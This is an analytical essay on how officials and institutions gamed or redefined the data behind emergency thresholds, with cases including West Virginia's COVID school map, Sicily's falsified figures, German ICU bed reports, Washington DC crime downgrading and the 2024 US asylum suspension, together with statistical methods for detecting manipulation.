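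Critics agreed that positivity was worth watching but didn't think it should override the case rate. Shahpar said the state should probably wait "until both numbers are good". Tomás Pueyo, a technology executive whose pandemic essays Marsh often cited, called a choice between the two measures "just stupid". The West Virginia Education Association, a teachers' union, filed a legal action to bring back the Harvard metric and accused the governor of manipulating the state's own metric. In early October, Kanawha County was orange on Harvard's map but yellow on the state's, and its pupils had started returning to classrooms.

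Marsh replied that if the state used the worse of the two rates, "we would shoot ourselves in the foot again". He was right that requiring both would restore some of the incentive to avoid testing, since every case a county found would again count against it. But the state could have used other rules. California, for example, rewarded testing by adjusting case rates, and didn't let a low positivity cancel out a high case rate. West Virginia was also setting up free testing in every red and orange county within 24 hours, which would have increased testing under any rule.

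This second policy makes it hard to tell what the change of metric achieved. Marsh pointed to the rise in testing and a falling death rate, but the free testing began within a week of the new rule, so either could have caused the rise in testing. The state's transmission rate, once the highest in the country, also improved, but it had already dropped to 1.22 by September 16, the day after the announcement. Justice's own account does not help the state's case, since he said he had made up his mind "way, way, way before" the four-hour meeting with experts that preceded the change.

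### Who counts as a case

Monongalia County, home of West Virginia University, had the highest case rate in the state when the school year began. On September 8 Justice said students' cases would stay in the county's figure, then 34.2 per 100,000. "We know that WVU is part of the county," he said, according to WV MetroNews' *WVU coronavirus data to remain reflected in Monongalia numbers* (2020).

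Eight days later the state decided to count all the infected students isolating in one university building, Arnold Apartments, as a single case. The Dominion Post's *COVID-positive WVU students isolated at Arnold Apartments will count as 1 case* reported that 65 students were living there. Officials compared the building to a prison or nursing home because it had guards, controlled entry and nurses on call. They also said that people in their twenties made up 60% to 90% of the county's daily positives, and that they had seen no sign of spread to neighbouring counties. The rule was fairly narrow, because 118 of the university's 277 isolating students were off campus and still counted individually.

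The comparison with a prison is weak, though, because prisoners in an outbreak mostly catch the virus inside. These students moved into Arnold Apartments because they were already infected. They had caught the virus while living in and around Morgantown, so their cases were evidence of spread there. Isolation makes a student less likely to infect anyone else, but the case rate was supposed to measure how fast the virus was spreading, not how well the university contained it afterwards. The rule also gave the authorities a new way to lower the case rate. They were considering incentives for off-campus students to isolate on campus, which would have been good for public health and could also have removed those students from the count.

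The change affected the map by late September, when the state's data review panel moved Monongalia County from yellow to green because of "the exclusion of isolated students", according to West Virginia DHHR (2020), the state health department. The same notice lists more routine corrections that mattered just as much. Boone County went from orange to yellow after the panel reassigned six cases to another county, and Fayette went from orange to gold after it reassigned four. Barbour and Wyoming counties had so few cases that the panel averaged them over 14 days instead of seven, and both improved by a level. Morgan County moved to a worse level because the panel found two more cases. Five of the six changes went the way local schools wanted. The corrections may all have been right, but in a small county a clerical decision about where someone lives can determine whether schools open.

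San Diego County asked California for a broader exclusion in the same week. Its case rate was 7.9 per 100,000, above the limit of 7.0 for its tier, and a second week at that level would have closed indoor restaurants, gyms and churches. Without the cases at San Diego State University, the rate would have been 6.0, according to The Daily Aztec's *San Diego State finds itself caught in the middle*. County leaders argued that the university was a "community in a community", that the students' infections were not leading to hospitalizations, and that contact tracers had linked only seven outside cases to the university. They also noted that the state already excluded prisons from the count, as La Prensa San Diego reported.

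On September 15, the day before West Virginia announced its exception, Governor Gavin Newsom refused to exclude students from the county's rate. "You can't isolate, as if it's on an island, a campus community," he said. Three-quarters of the infected students lived off campus, which supports his point. A week later, Raftery (2020) reported in *County remains in red tier, avoids new shutdowns* that the county had still avoided the closures because its rate was just under the limit with the students included.

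### What counts as a test, and as a positive

West Virginia's positivity figure had another weakness, which became important as rapid tests spread. Local clinics mainly used PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material in a laboratory, and rapid antigen tests, which detect its proteins in about 15 minutes. The state called a positive rapid test a "probable" case until a PCR test confirmed it. Probable cases counted towards a county's case rate but not its positivity.

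My Buckhannon's *Map loophole allows Upshur County schools to stay open* worked through the consequences for one county in November 2020. In the week that decided its colour, Upshur County had 32 confirmed cases, 19 probable cases and 814 tests. Its case rate was in the red range, but its positivity was 32 out of 814, or 3.9%, so the county was yellow and its schools could open. If laboratories had confirmed nine more of the probable cases in time, positivity would have been about 5.0%, just over the limit for gold, and the county would have been orange. Slow laboratories therefore had the same effect as a lower infection rate, even if nobody planned it. The distinction between confirmed and probable cases had mattered little while rapid tests were rare, but by November those tests often produced nearly half of a week's reported cases.

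Iowa made a similar mistake with larger consequences. It required public schools to teach in person unless their county's positivity exceeded 15%, in which case a district could apply to teach remotely. Srinivas, Shim, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Data Accuracy and Transparency for Policymaking*, tracked the state's published figures independently and identified two errors that the health department confirmed:

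- The department included antigen tests in the total number of tests but left out their positive results, so every positive antigen test in effect counted as a negative.
- When someone took a second test, the department recorded the result under the date of that person's first test, which could be months earlier.

Correcting the antigen error raised Iowa's positivity from 5.0% to 14.2%, according to Srinivas and colleagues. That jump probably reflects a short period or a backlog entered all at once. Bleeding Heartland's *State will count antigen tests toward COVID-19 case totals* (2020) put the total at about 10,000 antigen tests, about 1,000 of them positive, which is too few to move a long-run average that much. Correcting the dates raised positivity in 31 counties but lowered the statewide rate from 9.1% to 7.5%. Together, the two corrections changed the school plans of seven counties.

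The dating error does not look like gaming, because it made the state as a whole look worse. The officials' conduct after they found it is harder to defend. The Associated Press (2020) reported that Caitlin Pedati, the state's medical director, said she had learned of the problem in late July, yet on August 6 the governor published county rates based on the flawed data to help schools and parents decide what to do.

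Other states changed or blurred their definitions earlier in the pandemic. Politico found that health departments in at least 12 states had inflated or deflated their counts of people who tested positive, in some cases to meet reopening criteria sooner, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *States reportedly alter COVID-19 data amid reopening*. Some had changed who counted as a case and others what counted as a test. The number of states is weak evidence of motive. *States accused of fudging or bungling COVID-19 testing data* (Smith, Long and Amy, 2020) described accusations in May 2020 that ranged from incompetence to deliberate sleight of hand.

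KFF Health News' *How states are counting their tests is providing misleading picture* noted that Virginia, Texas, Georgia and Vermont all added antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection rather than a current one, to their totals of viral tests. The CDC did the same with national figures. In Georgia, 57,000 of the reported tests, about 14%, were antibody tests. If a state's true positivity is 10% and antibody tests make up 14% of the denominator, but none of their positives are counted in the numerator, its positivity appears to be 8.6%. Adding antibody tests also makes the volume of testing look larger, which could help a state meet the White House criteria.

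Even with accurate data and a single kind of test, positivity depends on whether the authority counts tests or people. Someone who tests negative every week adds many negatives to a count of tests but only one to a count of people. In February 2021, Utah published both figures for the same seven days, 7.3% by tests and 15.4% by people (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2021). Iowa reported 4.5% and 7.1% that month, then stopped publishing the higher figure. It removed its page of school district positivity rates the same afternoon.

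The Iowa Auditor of State's *Report on a Review of the State of Iowa’s Reporting* (2022) explains that the CDC accepts counting people, counting tests, or a hybrid of the two, and considers any of these methods useful if a state applies it consistently. The CDC counts tests. But a threshold of 5% or 15% has no fixed meaning unless the rule specifies the method, and a state that switches from people to tests can halve its reading immediately. South Carolina switched in the same month, and the subheading of its press release, *DHEC Announces Change in the Way COVID-19 Percent Positive Is Calculated* (2021), said that spread "remains at elevated levels".

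Audits offer limited protection against this kind of change. Iowa's auditor recalculated the state's published rates, matched them to within half a percentage point and called them materially accurate. Such a check can catch invented figures and bad arithmetic, but it can't show whether the state counted the right things.

### Hospital capacity and the number of beds

Hospital occupancy seems harder to dilute than positivity, because a hospital can't add beds as easily as a county can add tests. But the number of intensive care beds still depends on how many a hospital is willing to convert and staff. Texas governor Greg Abbott had cited hospital capacity as a key metric when he allowed businesses to reopen, and in June 2020 the Texas Medical Center, a group of 21 hospitals in Houston, was publishing daily charts of it.

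On June 24 the centre's leaders warned that COVID-19 patients were arriving at an "alarming rate". The next day its charts showed intensive care at 100% of base capacity, and the centre then stopped updating them for almost three days, according to The Texas Tribune. The new charts emphasized the beds that the hospitals could still add. They replaced references to "unsustainable" surge capacity with numbered phases and changed many of the red and yellow warning colours to blue, according to CBS News' *Texas City Criticized For Change*.

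The hospitals had filled all 1,330 phase-one beds, and the later phases could add nearly 900 more. Occupancy was therefore 100% if only phase-one beds were counted, but about 60% if the later phases were included.

The hospitals said the old charts had misled people. David Callender, who ran one of the hospital groups, described panicked calls from officials and journalists who thought Houston had no intensive care beds left. James McDeavitt of Baylor College of Medicine said that there was "plenty of capacity". The hospitals' explanation is reasonable, since hospitals do expand intensive care in a crisis and the members had trained and hired staff for it. But Lina Hidalgo, the county's top elected official, called the timing "suspect", and Houston's mayor asked the centre to go back to its original reporting. The Houston Chronicle reported that Abbott had complained to hospital executives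 about headlines on intensive care capacity. His spokesman denied that the governor had suggested publishing less data.

Both definitions were accurate, but occupancy of all possible beds shows how close hospitals are to turning patients away, while occupancy of ordinary beds shows how far they have already departed from normal operation. The second matters more to an official deciding whether an emergency is over. Hidalgo's staff used the centre's data in their projections, and she said the sudden change could weaken the county's message that residents should stay at home. By then, the number of COVID-19 patients in the county's intensive care beds had risen more than 52% since May 26.

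## False and selective reporting by interested parties

Houston's hospitals changed their charts in public, so anyone could compare the old definition with the new one. A party bound by the emergency rules that also supplies the data can change the reported figure without changing the definition. It can leave events out, report them late or record them as something else, all of which are harder for outsiders to see.

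### What a reported count consists of

On average, a reported count equals the number of events that really happened multiplied by three probabilities:

C = N · d · r · k

N is the true number of events. The detection rate, d, is the chance that anyone in authority learns of an event. The reporting rate, r, is the chance that a detected event reaches the central record in time, and k is the chance that a reported event is placed in a category that counts. Suppose 1,000 people in a county catch a virus in a week. If tests detect half of them, laboratories send 90% of those results in time, and the health department classifies 90% of the results it receives as confirmed cases, the county reports 405 cases.

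Because the factors multiply, several small distortions can make a large one. If testing sites, laboratories and the health department each lower their own factor by a tenth, the count falls by 27%. A rule that compares the count with a fixed threshold is vulnerable to any error in the product. A rule that looks for a downward trend, like the White House criteria, works as long as the product stays constant, since a county that always misses 60% of infections will still see a real decline. But if reporting gets steadily worse, the epidemic appears to shrink.

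| Factor | Ways to lower it | Ways to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (d) | Test fewer people; make it harder to report a crime | Open testing sites; send out more patrols |
| Reporting (r) | Withhold results, or delay them past the data cut-off | Clear a backlog; report the same event twice |
| Classification (k) | Record a serious crime as a lesser one; treat a positive result as unconfirmed | Include probable cases; record a minor crime as a serious one |

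Interference with detection leaves the least evidence, because nobody records an event that nobody noticed. For crime, the best check is a survey of the public, such as the US government's, which asks people about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they called the police. PolitiFact puts the reporting rate in urban areas at 38%. A withheld report usually survives somewhere else, such as in a laboratory's files. A false classification is the easiest to check, because someone can reread the original description of the event. An organization controls both r and k if it records events and also decides which ones count, as an AI company may do with incidents involving its own models.

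### Sicily's daily figures

In March 2021 Italian police put three people who worked for Sicily's regional government under house arrest on suspicion of falsifying the island's COVID-19 data. At the time, Italy sorted its 20 regions into white, yellow, orange and red tiers, with the heaviest restrictions in red. The national government decided whether to tighten or loosen restrictions using weekly monitoring by the National Health Institute, which relied on figures that the regions sent it every day. Sicily's government therefore supplied data used to set the restrictions on its own region.

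According to BreakingNews.ie (2021), the police said they had evidence of some 40 forgeries since November 2020 and that the suspects had altered the numbers of tests, cases and deaths. Investigators suspected the aim was to avoid a tough lockdown. Blitz Quotidiano reports the charges as material and ideological falsification. In Italian law, material falsification means forging or altering a document, and ideological falsification means putting false statements into a genuine one.

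The best-known evidence was an intercepted phone call. Italian media reported that Ruggero Razza, the regional health minister, had told an official to "spread out a bit" some deaths that had come to light three days earlier in a small town near Catania. Razza denied wrongdoing and resigned, saying he wanted to protect the regional administration. The police said they believed he was partially involved but did not yet have any serious evidence against him. Siracusa Oggi's *Inchiesta sui dati covid in Sicilia, nelle intercettazioni spunta anche Siracusa* describes calls from mid-November 2020 in which suspects discussed swabs to "recover", probably positive results that the region had not yet passed on, and other data to spread out. These are allegations, and short excerpts from phone calls can be misleading.

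Spreading reports of deaths or cases over several days can change a weekly indicator only by moving some of them into another week. Suppose a region faces tighter rules above 250 cases a week, and finds 300 cases in one week and 150 in the next. If it holds back 60 cases until the second week, it reports 240 and then 210, staying below the limit both weeks. An auditor who adds up the two weeks would still find all 450 cases, but comparing the date of each test with the date the region reported it would expose the delay.

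Delaying case reports works only if the outbreak is about to subside. If a region finds 300, 330 and 360 cases in three successive weeks and reports 240 each time, it has 60 unreported cases after the first week, 150 after the second and 270 after the third. Officials who expected a short peak could start by delaying a few reports and then have to hide more cases every week.

Officials can have an honest reason to spread late reports over several days. If a hospital reports ten old deaths at once, adding them all to today's figure creates a false spike. The proper solution is to assign each death to the day it occurred. An official who instead picks dates to make the curve look smooth introduces another error, and a region whose tier depends on the result should not be trusted with that choice.

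### Free intensive care beds in Germany

Unlike the Sicilian officials, who allegedly wanted figures that looked better than the truth, some German hospitals had a financial reason to want worse ones. The federal government compensated hospitals for empty beds during the pandemic, on condition, among others, that less than 25% of the intensive care beds that hospitals in the area could operate were free. If those hospitals can operate 100 such beds and 70 are occupied, 30% are free and the hospitals do not qualify. If they leave seven free beds out of their reports, 23 of 93 beds appear to be free, which is 24.7% and meets the condition.

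The Robert Koch Institute (RKI), Germany's public health agency, kept the register of these beds with DIVI, the society for intensive care and emergency medicine. On January 11, 2021, the RKI wrote to the health ministry that it suspected some hospitals of reporting fewer beds than they had. The Federal Audit Office described the letter in a report to parliament that June. *Bundesrechnungshof rechnet nach* (2021), a short paper by Autorengruppe Thesenpapiere, a group that had long criticized the government's use of pandemic data, quotes the audit at length.

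The institute had three reasons for its suspicion. People had called and emailed to say that hospitals were increasingly having their financial controllers report beds, to avoid losing money. Some state governments had asked the institute to revise past figures for free beds, but only for periods that affected the payments. When the number of patients in intensive care fell for a time, the share of free beds stayed low.

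To illustrate the third reason, suppose an area has 76 patients in 100 intensive care beds, so 24% are free. If ten patients leave, 34% should be free. If the hospitals still report 24%, they must be listing only about 87 beds, so 13 are missing from the register. There may be a good reason for this, because a hospital needs nurses as well as a ventilator to operate a bed, and it may move nurses to other wards as soon as its intensive care unit empties.

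The requests for revisions look more suspicious, because honest mistakes should turn up in all periods, not only those when money is at stake. Still, a hospital may not bother to correct a mistake until it costs the hospital money. The register could then be biased even if every correction were accurate, because errors in the hospitals' favour would remain.

The ministry responded on February 8 by telling the institute to accept only corrections it could verify and to ask for reasons when a request looked odd. According to the audit, the ministry did not inform the states or the advisory board that was supposed to oversee the payments. The institute had also recommended that the ministry stop tying the payments to the register entirely.

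The Federal Audit Office said that hospitals had possibly used their reports to reach the threshold sooner, and that the data remained open to influence, "at least" by accident. Its harshest criticism was of the €10.2 billion the government paid hospitals for empty beds in 2020. It called this massive overcompensation because the money covered the ordinary business risk of having too few patients. That sum is not an estimate of what false reports cost. DIVI rejected the charge that hospitals had manipulated the register.

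A later audit by the same office makes the innocent explanation more plausible, although it concerned a different payment, a subsidy of €50,000 for each new intensive care bed. Bundesrechnungshof's *Bericht nach § 88 Absatz 2 BHO* (2024) found that the government had paid €681 million, enough for about 13,600 beds, but that the statistics showed no such increase. The number of beds ready for use had fallen steadily since October 2020 for lack of nurses. Germany had also suspended its minimum staffing levels for intensive care from March to July 2020, so a bed that a hospital could properly list in June might not have qualified in the autumn. The suspicion is hard to settle because, according to the same audit, the ministry had no valid figure for how many intensive care beds existed at the start of 2020, so there is nothing to compare the hospitals' reports with.

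The danger in this case is that an emergency measure lasts too long. The Federal Audit Office pointed out that officials also used looming bed shortages to decide on other pandemic measures, and the institute had warned that the register was no longer suitable for judging the situation. Under a rule that lifted restrictions once 25% of beds were free, the restrictions could have ended only if hospitals gave up their compensation.

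The auditors soundly recommended indicators that the recipients of payments could not influence, such as hospital admission rates, but some of the alternatives can be influenced too. One of the institute's other measures was COVID-19 patients as a share of the intensive care beds that hospitals could operate. If an area has 20 such patients and 100 beds, the share is 20%, but leaving seven beds out of the report raises it to 21.5%. A count of patients avoids this problem.

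### Washington's crime figures

In August 2025 President Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, D.C., took control of the city's police and deployed the National Guard. The police takeover lasted a month regardless of the crime figures, but the argument over whether there was an emergency depended on them. Critics cited police data showing that crime was falling. The administration replied that the police had falsified the data, and pointed to a district commander whom the department had suspended over alleged changes to crime reports. Both sides therefore had an interest in what investigators would find.

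The allegations mostly concern k, the classification factor. The department publishes a daily count of nine serious offences. If an officer records one of these offences as a slightly less serious one, the incident stays in the police database but is left out of the public count.

*Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, drew on interviews with eight police commanders. It concluded that the police chief, Pamela Smith, had put so much pressure on them over the published crime categories that they lowered the numbers, sometimes on instruction. One commander described a shooting in which nobody was hit. The commander considered it an assault with a dangerous weapon, which the daily count includes, but a superior sent word that it was "endangerment with a firearm", which the count leaves out.

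Five days later, the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff published *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), which drew the opposite conclusion from the same interviews. In it, one commander denies being pressured to downgrade crimes and thinks that most endangerment cases would previously have been recorded as unlawful discharge, an even lesser offence. Another, Commander B, points out that a district that hides crime will lose officers to other districts. The Republican report quotes Commander B as saying that the leadership's goal was to report the lowest possible crime at the end of the year. Commander B's two statements may both be true. The Republicans had not released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not check how either side had selected its quotations.

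Federal prosecutors had better evidence, since they examined the actual crime reports. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for the city, announced in December 2025 that her office had reviewed nearly 6,000 reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. Fox News quoted her as saying that police had misclassified "a significant number" of the reports, which made crime appear lower, but that the conduct was not criminal. FOX 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'* reported that a leaked draft blamed a "culture of coercive fear" under Smith. House Oversight Democrats noted that the draft gave little support to the story about shootings. It identified only six misclassified endangerment cases and ten misclassified aggravated assaults. The aggravated assaults should have been classified as assaults with a dangerous weapon, but none of the endangerment cases should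 have been.

Theft seems to have been a bigger problem. The department's internal investigation, obtained by The Washington Times (2026), linked 19 officers to misconduct over crime data and left 13 facing dismissal. Investigators said one captain had downgraded 360 theft reports to "taking property without right", which is not in the daily count. The captain admitted labelling crimes improperly and blamed extreme pressure at crime briefings. The suspended commander had reclassified 157 offences and said he did so to make the classifications accurate.

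Smith, who resigned in December, has denied manipulating statistics. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* reports that the internal investigation did not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. She may not have needed to, because commanders who expected to be publicly reprimanded or demoted whenever their crime numbers rose had reason enough to downgrade reports on their own.

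The city's mayor then asked for another inquiry. In *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls*, the D.C. Office of the Inspector General (2026) examined the department's safeguards from 2015 to 2025 and found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown". Around 2013 the department had closed the unit that independently checked whether each classification matched the officer's description. Authorized users could change the offence in an approved report without a second approval or any notice to the officer who wrote it. The records system logged these changes, but no unit routinely read the log. The inspector general did not test whether past figures were accurate. Newsday (2026) reported in July that neither the prosecutors nor the House committee had found grounds for criminal charges, and that 11 of the 13 officers were still on leave.

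Police did downgrade hundreds of reports, and the published figures understated some crimes, but that doesn't mean crime was rising. If the true number of crimes had stayed level while the count fell by a quarter, the share of crimes counted, k, would also have had to fall by a quarter across the whole city, for example from 0.90 to 0.68. Killings are hard to reclassify, and they have fallen every year since 2023. *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025) quotes experts who called the murder figures "very reliable" and said that violent crime had declined. The commanders, including the one who described the shooting, told the House committee the same.

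### Bunching and density tests

Investigators in Sicily had a wiretap and those in Washington had a confession, but analysts usually have neither and must look for signs of manipulation in the figures. The most direct sign is bunching, an excess of readings just on the favourable side of a threshold and a shortage just on the other side. Infections and crimes occur regardless of where the threshold is set, so without interference the readings should be distributed smoothly across it.

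Suppose counties face restrictions above 7 daily cases per 100,000, and an analyst collects 400 weekly readings between 6 and 8. If the readings are evenly spread, about 40 should fall between 6.8 and 7.0 and another 40 between 7.0 and 7.2. Suppose the analyst instead finds 54 just below the threshold and 26 just above it. If each of these 80 readings were equally likely to fall on either side, 54 or more would fall below the threshold only about 0.1% of the time.

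Real readings are rarely spread evenly. Low ones may simply be more common than high ones, which would put more of them below any line the analyst drew. A density test allows for this. The analyst fits one smooth curve to the distribution of readings below the threshold, c, and a separate one to the distribution above it, then compares the heights of the two curves where they meet the threshold:

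θ = ln f(c+) − ln f(c−)

Here f(c+) is the height just above the threshold and f(c−) the height just below it. A smooth distribution gives a θ near zero. If we roughly substitute the example's raw counts for the curves, θ is ln(26/54), or −0.73, with a standard error of about 0.24. That is three standard errors from zero, so the jump is unlikely to be due to chance. In the German case the favourable side was also below the threshold, so shading would appear as too many areas with slightly less than 25% of beds free.

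A jump shows a response to the threshold, but not that anyone lied. Danish municipalities took precautions near their limit, and if these kept some of them just below it, the test would give the same result as if they had forged their reports. West Virginians who took extra tests to improve their county's colour would also have produced bunching, even though every result was accurate. Analysts can help distinguish caution from forgery by checking whether hospital admissions also dropped in the places just below the threshold, because forgery would not reduce admissions as real caution does.

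The absence of a jump at the threshold doesn't prove that the reports are honest either. An official who removes a tenth of all cases every week shifts the whole distribution without creating a gap at the threshold, and so does a careful forger who aims well below the limit. Washington's police had no threshold to stay under, only pressure to report the lowest number possible, so a density test would not have detected any manipulation.

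Pandemic data also break some of the test's assumptions. In a Danish parish of 5,000 people, each case adds 20 to the rate per 100,000, so the rate can be 380 or 400 but nothing in between, and the distribution is lumpy everywhere. Daily readings of a seven-day total overlap, so the analyst has far fewer independent readings than days of data. California's weekly county rates would suit the test better. But the state calculated those rates and adjusted them for the amount of testing, so a county that wanted to land just under 7 could not easily tell how many cases it had to leave out.

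Figures that someone has spread out by hand, as the Sicilian suspects allegedly did, may be detectable because they are too smooth. If a region averages 16 deaths a day and they occur independently, a Poisson distribution puts the daily number between 15 and 17 only 29% of the time. The chance of seven such days in a row is about 1 in 5,500. Daily deaths in real outbreaks usually vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, so a very smooth series is even more unusual. But an office that processes a fixed number of forms each day will also produce a smooth series, without intent to deceive.

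### Comparison with an independent series

Another method is to compare the suspect figures with a second series that the interested party does not control and that is independent of the particular factor in doubt. Washington's police also send crime data to the FBI, which uses its own definitions of offences. Those data can reveal some downgrading under the city's categories, but not crimes that the police never recorded, because both series start from police reports. House Oversight Democrats cited emergency room visits for gunshot wounds and data from the city's gunshot sensors, which do not depend on police reports in the same way but do not measure theft.

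Two accurate series can also disagree. For 2025, the police department's public site showed 126 homicides and the FBI's data showed 116. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General considered both correct because the two systems differ in their definitions, the agencies they include, and whether they use the date of the crime or the date of the report. A gap of that size does not prove manipulation by itself. A gap is better evidence of manipulation if it opens just when someone gains a reason to distort the figures, or if it closes once auditors arrive.

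Washington may offer an example of the second. The Washington Times reported that by mid-May 2026, after the investigations, police data showed killings down 36% from a year earlier and robberies down 26%, but assaults with a dangerous weapon up 37%. Officers may have stopped downgrading assaults because they now feared an audit more than a crime briefing. For that to explain the whole increase, the share of such assaults that police classified correctly would have had to rise by 37%, say from 70% to 96%. The prosecutors' draft included few misclassified assaults, so a change that large is doubtful and some of the rise may be real. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime in Washington, DC* (2026) found that six of the eight offences it tracked in the city fell in the first half of the year.

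The inspector general recommended that the police compare calls to the city's emergency line with the crime reports that follow, but the police have declined. The department objected that operators are not trained in the criminal code and that an officer at the scene will often reach a different view. The inspector general replied that the purpose was to find calls that never became reports, not to treat every difference as an error. In August 2025 a police supervisor who thought that three calls concerned the same event told a dispatcher to record them under a single number. The dispatcher questioned the instruction, and the calls turned out to concern three separate burglaries. If the dispatcher had said nothing, two of the burglaries would have gone unreported, and a review of police reports would not have found them.

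## Changing or ignoring the threshold

Washington's police commanders had to alter individual crime reports to lower the count, but a rule owner can change the outcome without altering the data. They can move the threshold, require the reading to stay below it for longer, or refuse to act on it. Rule owners usually do this publicly and give reasons, so the hard part is judging those reasons.

### The US asylum suspension of 2024

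On June 3, 2024, President Joe Biden suspended the entry of most migrants across the southern US border. During the suspension, most people who crossed without an appointment could not get asylum, the legal protection for people who face persecution at home. The suspension depended on the seven-day average of daily "encounters", which here meant people officers caught after they crossed between official ports of entry. The National Immigration Forum's *Q&A* explains that the suspension applied when the average reached 2,500. For the suspension to end, the average had to fall below 1,500 and then stay below 2,500 for another 14 days.

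This trigger had the hysteresis that the Danish and Californian rules lacked. At 2,000 encounters a day, the suspension would stay in force if encounters had fallen from 3,000, but would not start if they had risen from 1,000.

The threshold for ending the suspension was low by recent standards. The average had last been below 1,500 in July 2020, according to *President Biden Further Restricts Asylum Claims by Migrants at the U.S.-Mexico Border* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law. The National Immigration Forum calculated that it had been above 1,500 for 58% of the previous 24 years.

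The Departments of Homeland Security (DHS) and Justice (DOJ) wrote the asylum rule that went with the proclamation. They called 1,500 "a reasonable proxy" for the point at which the immigration system was no longer over capacity, as The Blaze, a conservative news site, reported. But capacity does not determine a single number. A Senate bill that Biden had supported in February would have required the use of similar emergency powers at an average of 5,000 encounters a day. The bill would also have paid for more officers, judges and detention space, which explains part of the difference.

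Encounters then dropped quickly. DHS and DOJ's *Securing the Border* (2024), the final version of the asylum rule, put the average from June 5 to August 31 at 59% below that of the preceding 13 months. The Congressional Research Service calculated an average of just over 1,800 a day from July to September in *The Biden Administration’s Revised Proclamation and Final Rule, “Securing the Border”* (2024). The seven-day average fell to 1,650 at one point before the amendment, according to internal DHS figures that CBS News reviewed.

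On September 27 Biden changed the end condition in two ways, set out in the Federal Register's *Amending Proclamation 10773* (2024):

- The average had to stay below 1,500 for 28 consecutive days before the 14-day wait began. One reading below 1,500 had been enough under the original terms.
- The count included all unaccompanied children. The original count had left out those from countries that do not border the United States.

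Each reading covers seven days, so 28 consecutive readings span 34 days. After a drop in crossings, the suspension could therefore end in 48 days at the earliest, up from 21.

Adding the children had much the same effect as lowering the threshold. Officers encountered 99,704 unaccompanied children in the 2024 fiscal year, and 70% of them, or about 190 a day, came from countries other than Mexico, according to the Congressional Research Service. At that rate, 1,350 encounters on the old count become 1,540 on the new one, and the old count would have to fall to about 1,310 to meet the condition. The effect was probably smaller by September, because fewer children were arriving by then.

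### The government's reasons and the critics' objections

The government mainly argued that a brief dip could end the suspension before the border had calmed down. It added that starting and stopping the rule would create "harmful operational burdens", because officers need time and coordination to switch procedures.

Unlike in the Danish parishes, random variation cannot be the problem here. A border with 1,800 encounters a day has 12,600 a week. If people crossed independently, chance would typically move that week's daily average by only about 16. Families and groups cross together, which increases the variation, but not nearly enough to lower the average from 1,800 to 1,500. A dip of that size would need a real cause, though the cause might soon pass. The law note mentioned two possible causes of the drop that summer: fewer people travel north in the hot months, and Mexico was keeping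 migrants away from the border.

A longer test helps prevent a temporary drop in encounters from ending the suspension. The original 14-day wait gave only weak protection, because the suspension would still end if encounters climbed back to 2,400 during the wait.

The government argued that unaccompanied children take more staff and time to process than adults, so leaving them out understated the strain on the system. This is correct if the indicator is supposed to measure capacity. But border agencies had dealt with large numbers of these children for years, so it is hard to see what they learned over the summer that they did not already know in June.

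ILRC (2024), a legal group for immigrants, objected to counting the children, whose arrivals could now prolong a suspension that did not apply to them. AILA, the American immigration lawyers' association, made the more basic point that the rule "predicates access to asylum on border numbers". Someone fleeing persecution cannot control how many other people cross that month.

The timing also drew suspicion. *President Biden Further Restricts Asylum Claims by Migrants at the U.S.-Mexico Border* mentioned reports that the administration was seeking ways to keep the restrictions in place even if the number of migrants fell below the thresholds. If those reports are right, officials had decided to keep the restrictions before they settled on their reasons. DHS and DOJ had reviewed more than 1,000 comments on the original rule, but they invited comments on the new end condition only until November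 6, five weeks after it took effect.

### What happened to the border reading

The Border Patrol caught 47,330 people in December 2024, or 1,527 a day (Isacson, 2025, *Weekly U.S.-Mexico Border Update*). This was just above the threshold on the new count but very probably below it on the old one, because leaving out 28 children a day would have been enough. The original terms would therefore probably have ended the suspension by mid-January 2025.

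The suspension continued under the amended terms. Nepyork's *Historic Low in U.S. Border Encounters, Apprehensions, and Zero Releases* cites DHS figures that put the seven-day average at 1,150 in the first half of January. When Biden left office on January 20, the average had been below 1,500 for 21 consecutive days. Seven more days would have completed the required 28, and the suspension could have ended around February 10.

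The decline in crossings lasted through December and January, which also weakens the case for the amendment. But this was clear only in hindsight, and nobody can know whether crossings would have risen again if the suspension had ended.

On January 20 President Donald Trump issued a stricter proclamation with no numerical end condition. It restricts asylum until the president finds that an "invasion" at the border has ceased, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *An Overview of Trump 2.0 Policies* (2026). The project believes Biden's restrictions would likely have stopped applying under their own terms in early 2025.

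Apprehensions kept falling. The House Homeland Security Committee's *January 25 Border Brief* (2025) reports 29,116 in January, about 940 a day, and its *Sep 25 Border Brief* (2025) reports an average of 279 a day in September. The September average was less than a fifth of Biden's threshold, but the threshold no longer had any effect.

Biden's rule also remained in effect after apprehensions dropped below 300 a day, as the federal district court in Washington noted in *Las Americas Immigrant Advocacy Center v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (May 2025). A low reading could not end the suspension until the Secretary of Homeland Security formally determined that it had been low enough, and the amended end condition set no deadline for doing so.

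The court struck down the rule's limit on asylum because the limit conflicted with immigration law. It treated the differences between the original and amended versions as irrelevant to the case, so it did not decide whether changing the end condition was justified. In April 2026 an appeals court also ruled against the asylum restrictions in Trump's proclamation, but that ruling had not taken effect by May 1.

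### Denmark's rising limits

Denmark raised its thresholds for closing a parish or municipality three times between April and July 2021, making restrictions less likely. The minimum of 20 cases in a parish did not change.

| In force from | Parish: weekly cases per 100,000 | Parish: test positivity | Municipality: weekly cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 12 | 400 | 2% | 200 |
| April 30 | 500 | 2.5% | 250 |
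| May 28 | 600 | 3% | 300 |
| July 16 | 1,000 | 3% | 500 |

On April 30 the authorities also waived the usual requirement of seven consecutive days. Any closed parish that was not above the new limits that day had to reopen. According to Sundhedsministeriet's published closure dates, seven of the 13 parish closures that began in April ended that day, and no parish remained closed.

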